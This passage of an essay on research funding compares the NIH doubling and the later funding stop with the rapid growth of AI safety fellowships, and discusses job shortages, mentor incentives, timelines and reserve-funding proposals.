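### How much of this the doubling caused

Some of the most striking figures about young scientists describe changes that began long before 1998:

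| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average age at first major NIH grant | 35.2 (1970) | 42.9 (2005) |
| Share of grants to scientists aged 35 or under | 22% (1980) | 3% (2005) |
| Wait for federal funding after getting a research post | 1 year (1980) | 4 to 5 years (by 2014) |

The average age at a first major grant had already reached 37.3 by the mid-1980s. Freeman and Van Reenen say the doubling neither created nor solved the problem of older scientists winning most of the grants. Alberts and colleagues date the shortage of research money to around 1990 and say it worsened after 2003. They wrote mainly from experience, and one of them, Harold Varmus, had run the NIH when the doubling began, so their article is more an informed opinion than a test of causes.

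Given the timing, the sudden stop probably hurt people who had trained during the boom, but it is less clear that the growth itself was too fast. The Radiation Laboratory grew far faster than the NIH and then closed, without a similar crisis among its staff. Most of them could return to universities, which were expanding after the war, whereas the NIH's trainees had spent years preparing for posts that did not yet exist.

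The same could happen in AI safety. If the field's technical staff of 604 grows by 21% a year and 5% leave each year, employers need about 157 new people a year, but they need only 30 if growth stops. Fellowships, which may train more than 2,000 people in 2026, would take time to adjust because their funders have already paid for the next cohorts and people tend to keep applying while the subject is in the news.

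### Where the comparison with the NIH fails

An AI safety fellow who fails to find a job in the field has lost much less than a biologist in the same position. Biomedical PhD graduates are 37 on average when they get their first tenure-track job, while a fellowship lasts less than fifteen months even with the longest extension. Fellows who were software engineers can usually return to that work, but those who left university to join the field or have worked only at safety organisations have less to fall back on.

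Mentors also have different incentives. A biology professor needs trainees to produce the results that win the next grant, and so has a reason to train more people than the field can employ. MATS's volunteer mentors have much less to gain from an extra fellow. But a programme that reports its success by the number of people it trains has a similar reason to keep expanding.

The NIH's problems took years to develop. If advanced AI arrives in five years, a funder might reasonably accept a shortage of jobs in 2033 in exchange for more research in 2028. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that a sudden increase is sometimes better than a gradual one. But training time still matters under short timelines, because the field can't replace the hours a senior researcher spends teaching someone who never gets a job.

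The economists' recommendation to fund a younger scientist over an equally good older one depends even more on timing. They favour the younger one because he or she has more years to use what they learn from the research. If only the next five years matter, a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old have the same number of useful years left, and the argument no longer holds. A funder with short timelines should care mainly about who can contribute soonest, and that will often be the established professor.

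Their advice about sudden stops in funding is useful whatever the timeline. They suggest adding money to each grant for universities to keep in reserve and spend on salaries when funding levels off. A tenth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, enough for about six more grants of average size, could have supported the best of the first 60 teams while AISI decided what to fund next. Alberts and colleagues recommend that laboratories employ more permanent staff scientists, who can train newcomers and run daily work as well as do research. An AI safety organisation could likewise use part of its training budget to give a good former fellow a permanent job that includes supervision.
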